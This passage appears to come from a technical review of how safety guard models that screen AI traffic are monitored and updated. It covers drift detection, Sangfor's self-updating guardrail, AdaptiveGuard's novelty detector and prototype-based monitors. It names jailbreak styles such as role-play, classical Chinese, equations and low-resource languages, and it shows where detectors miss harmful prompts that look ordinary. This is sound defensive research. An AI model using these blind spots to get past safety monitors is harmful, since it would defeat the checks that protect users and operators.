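If 80% of the earlier scores were below 0.5 but only 55% of the latest hundred are, the gap is at least 0.25. Across four classifiers and five kinds of change, the method gave a correct alarm in 86.8% of trials. When it compared the latest hundred requests, the alarm came after about 40 new requests on average. But these shifts were large, because the original traffic was harmless and the changed traffic was mostly harmful. If 100 new harmful requests join a million others, they change the cumulative distribution by at most 0.01 percentage points,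 which is far too little for this method to detect. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on mixed production traffic until Leong recalibrated the method on representative requests.

Updating the encoder, or the language model whose hidden states the monitor reads, can also invalidate the stored prototypes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this with random noise, which reduced a classifier's accuracy to chance while its confidence stayed high. A real update may have different effects. The operator should keep the original texts to recompute every prototype after an update.

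### Sangfor's self-updating guardrail

Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, has put much of this process into practice. It sells a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters that screens its customers' AI traffic. Between April and June 2026, it updated the guard with a largely automatic system. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes that system and six of the threats involved. Three were new in form (requests written in classical Chinese, as role-play, or as equations), and three were new in content (false claims about which country owns a territory, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling).

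Before the updates, the guard caught only 42.58% of harmful gambling requests. On role-play, it caught 97.38% of harmful requests but also flagged 66.87% of harmless ones. No single change to the threshold could fix both problems, because a stricter threshold would flag even more harmless role-play and a looser one would miss even more harmful gambling requests. The test sets came largely from traffic that the guard had misjudged, so these figures probably overstate its usual error rates.

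To find harmful categories that nobody has named yet, the system gives each request a novelty score,

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in \text{NN}_{10}(x)}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a sentence encoder and $\text{NN}_{10}(x)$ is the set of the ten training examples nearest to $x$. The score is thus the average cosine distance to those ten. Sangfor computes the same score for every training example, leaving that example out, and takes the 99th percentile as the cut-off. It then clusters the requests above the cut-off and sends a cluster to its security staff once it has at least 30 members. The staff decide whether the cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

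If live traffic resembled the training examples, this cut-off would set aside about 1% of it, as in the invented example. The minimum of 30 keeps reviewers from spending time on oddities, but it also causes delay. Suppose the 100 new harmful requests a day come from ten scams, and the monitor sets aside six requests a day from each. Each scam would take five days of pooled traffic to reach 30. A case as rare as the severe incidents that Anthropic found might never reach 30, so an operator should also have someone read a sample of the unclustered requests.

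Once the staff confirm a threat, they supply a written description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is new in form, the models rewrite old harmful and harmless requests in the new style, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the style itself as harmful. If its content is new, the harmless examples share its topic. For gambling, one harmless example is a question about how banks can detect illegal money flows.

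The system keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. It keeps a larger share of the easy ones from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the guard already handles better. Leaving out the easy examples entirely made the updated guard clearly worse:

| Guard | Gambling: recall | Gambling: false positives | Role-play: recall | Role-play: false positives |
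|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Updated with hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Updated with some easy examples too | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Each round retrains the guard from its base model on all the examples kept so far, so Sangfor can discard a bad round completely. The new version goes live only if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. After six rounds, scores on six general safety benchmarks were about the same as before or slightly higher.

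An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. In the first two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that write the examples are weak. Closing a threat means passing these tests, which doesn't show that the misuse has stopped.

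The 14 successes are also weak evidence of how well the novelty score works. Sangfor mostly learns of new jailbreaks from customers, its own security tests, research papers and forums. It learns of new harm categories mainly from customers. A bank, for example, may notice that the guard is letting gambling requests through. The company doesn't report how many of the 15 threats the score found. The study does show how fast an operator can respond after somebody has noticed a problem.

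### AdaptiveGuard and ordinary-looking harms

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guard whose novelty detector triggers updates automatically. The detector is similar to MLPM with a distance limit, set at the 99th percentile of training distances.

In one test, the detector separated ordinary prompts from ten kinds of jailbreak with an F1 of 96.1. The jailbreaks included requests translated into Zulu or encoded as strings of letters and digits, so most looked very different from ordinary text. The encoder had also trained on about 17,000 other jailbreaks as examples of unusual input. When the guard then trained on the detected prompts, it usually reached its best detection rate on a new kind of attack after only two updates.

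Sangfor compared this design with its own on the six threats. AdaptiveGuard's detector didn't detect the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, so the guard never updated. Its F1 was 18.80 on the territorial claims and 70.05 on the safety advice, while flagging everything would have scored about 69 and 82. One harmful safety prompt advised switching on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas, but it reads much like correct advice. On the other four threats, the detector flagged 20% to 60% of the examples. Sangfor didn't report how its own novelty score did on the two threats that AdaptiveGuard missed. That score uses a different encoder and individual examples instead of means, but it could still miss harmful prompts with wording this ordinary.

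The rarity of misuse would also be a problem for AdaptiveGuard. Its reported precision and recall imply that it set aside about 3.5% of ordinary prompts, more than the intended 1%. In the invented traffic of a million requests a day, that would be about 35,000 harmless prompts, far more than all the new misuse. Yang, Fu and colleagues tested the updates only with actual jailbreak prompts, and they describe no human check before an update. If the guard treated every prompt it set aside as an attack, it could learn to block harmless requests just because they were unusual.

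### What carries over to prototypes

Both systems retrain a guard model, but much of Sangfor's procedure would work with prototypes, because the novelty score, the clustering and the human confirmation don't depend on the type of guard. The update could be far quicker, since kNNGuard can rebuild a small bank in seconds. An operator could store the 30 confirmed examples, along with harmless ones on the same topic, soon after the staff finish their two hours of work. To reverse a mistake, the operator would only need to restore the previous bank.

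Prototypes can't learn a new distinction. Retraining a guard can separate its representations of gambling tips and warnings against gambling, but if a fixed encoder puts them in the same place, adding more examples of each won't separate them. Piet and colleagues' frozen model performed almost perfectly with human labels, which suggests that fixed embeddings can be good enough for new jailbreaks. None of these studies tested whether they are good enough for new harms in ordinary language. An operator can test this by holding back some of the confirmed examples and checking whether the updated monitor judges them correctly.

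Uber's process for updating its lists would also suit a policy set. Errors and odd requests in live traffic can start an investigation, but they never change the active policy automatically. Pal and colleagues keep the examples that suggested a change separate from the ones that test it, and put near-duplicates in the same group. They also limit how many examples can come from any one source, which would make it harder for one person to move a prototype by sending the same request repeatedly. After a person approves a change, the new policy first runs in "shadow mode", where it is applied to real traffic without affecting users, and then on a small share of traffic. In the Morse example, a shadow run would have shown the homework questions changing from allowed to flagged before any user noticed.
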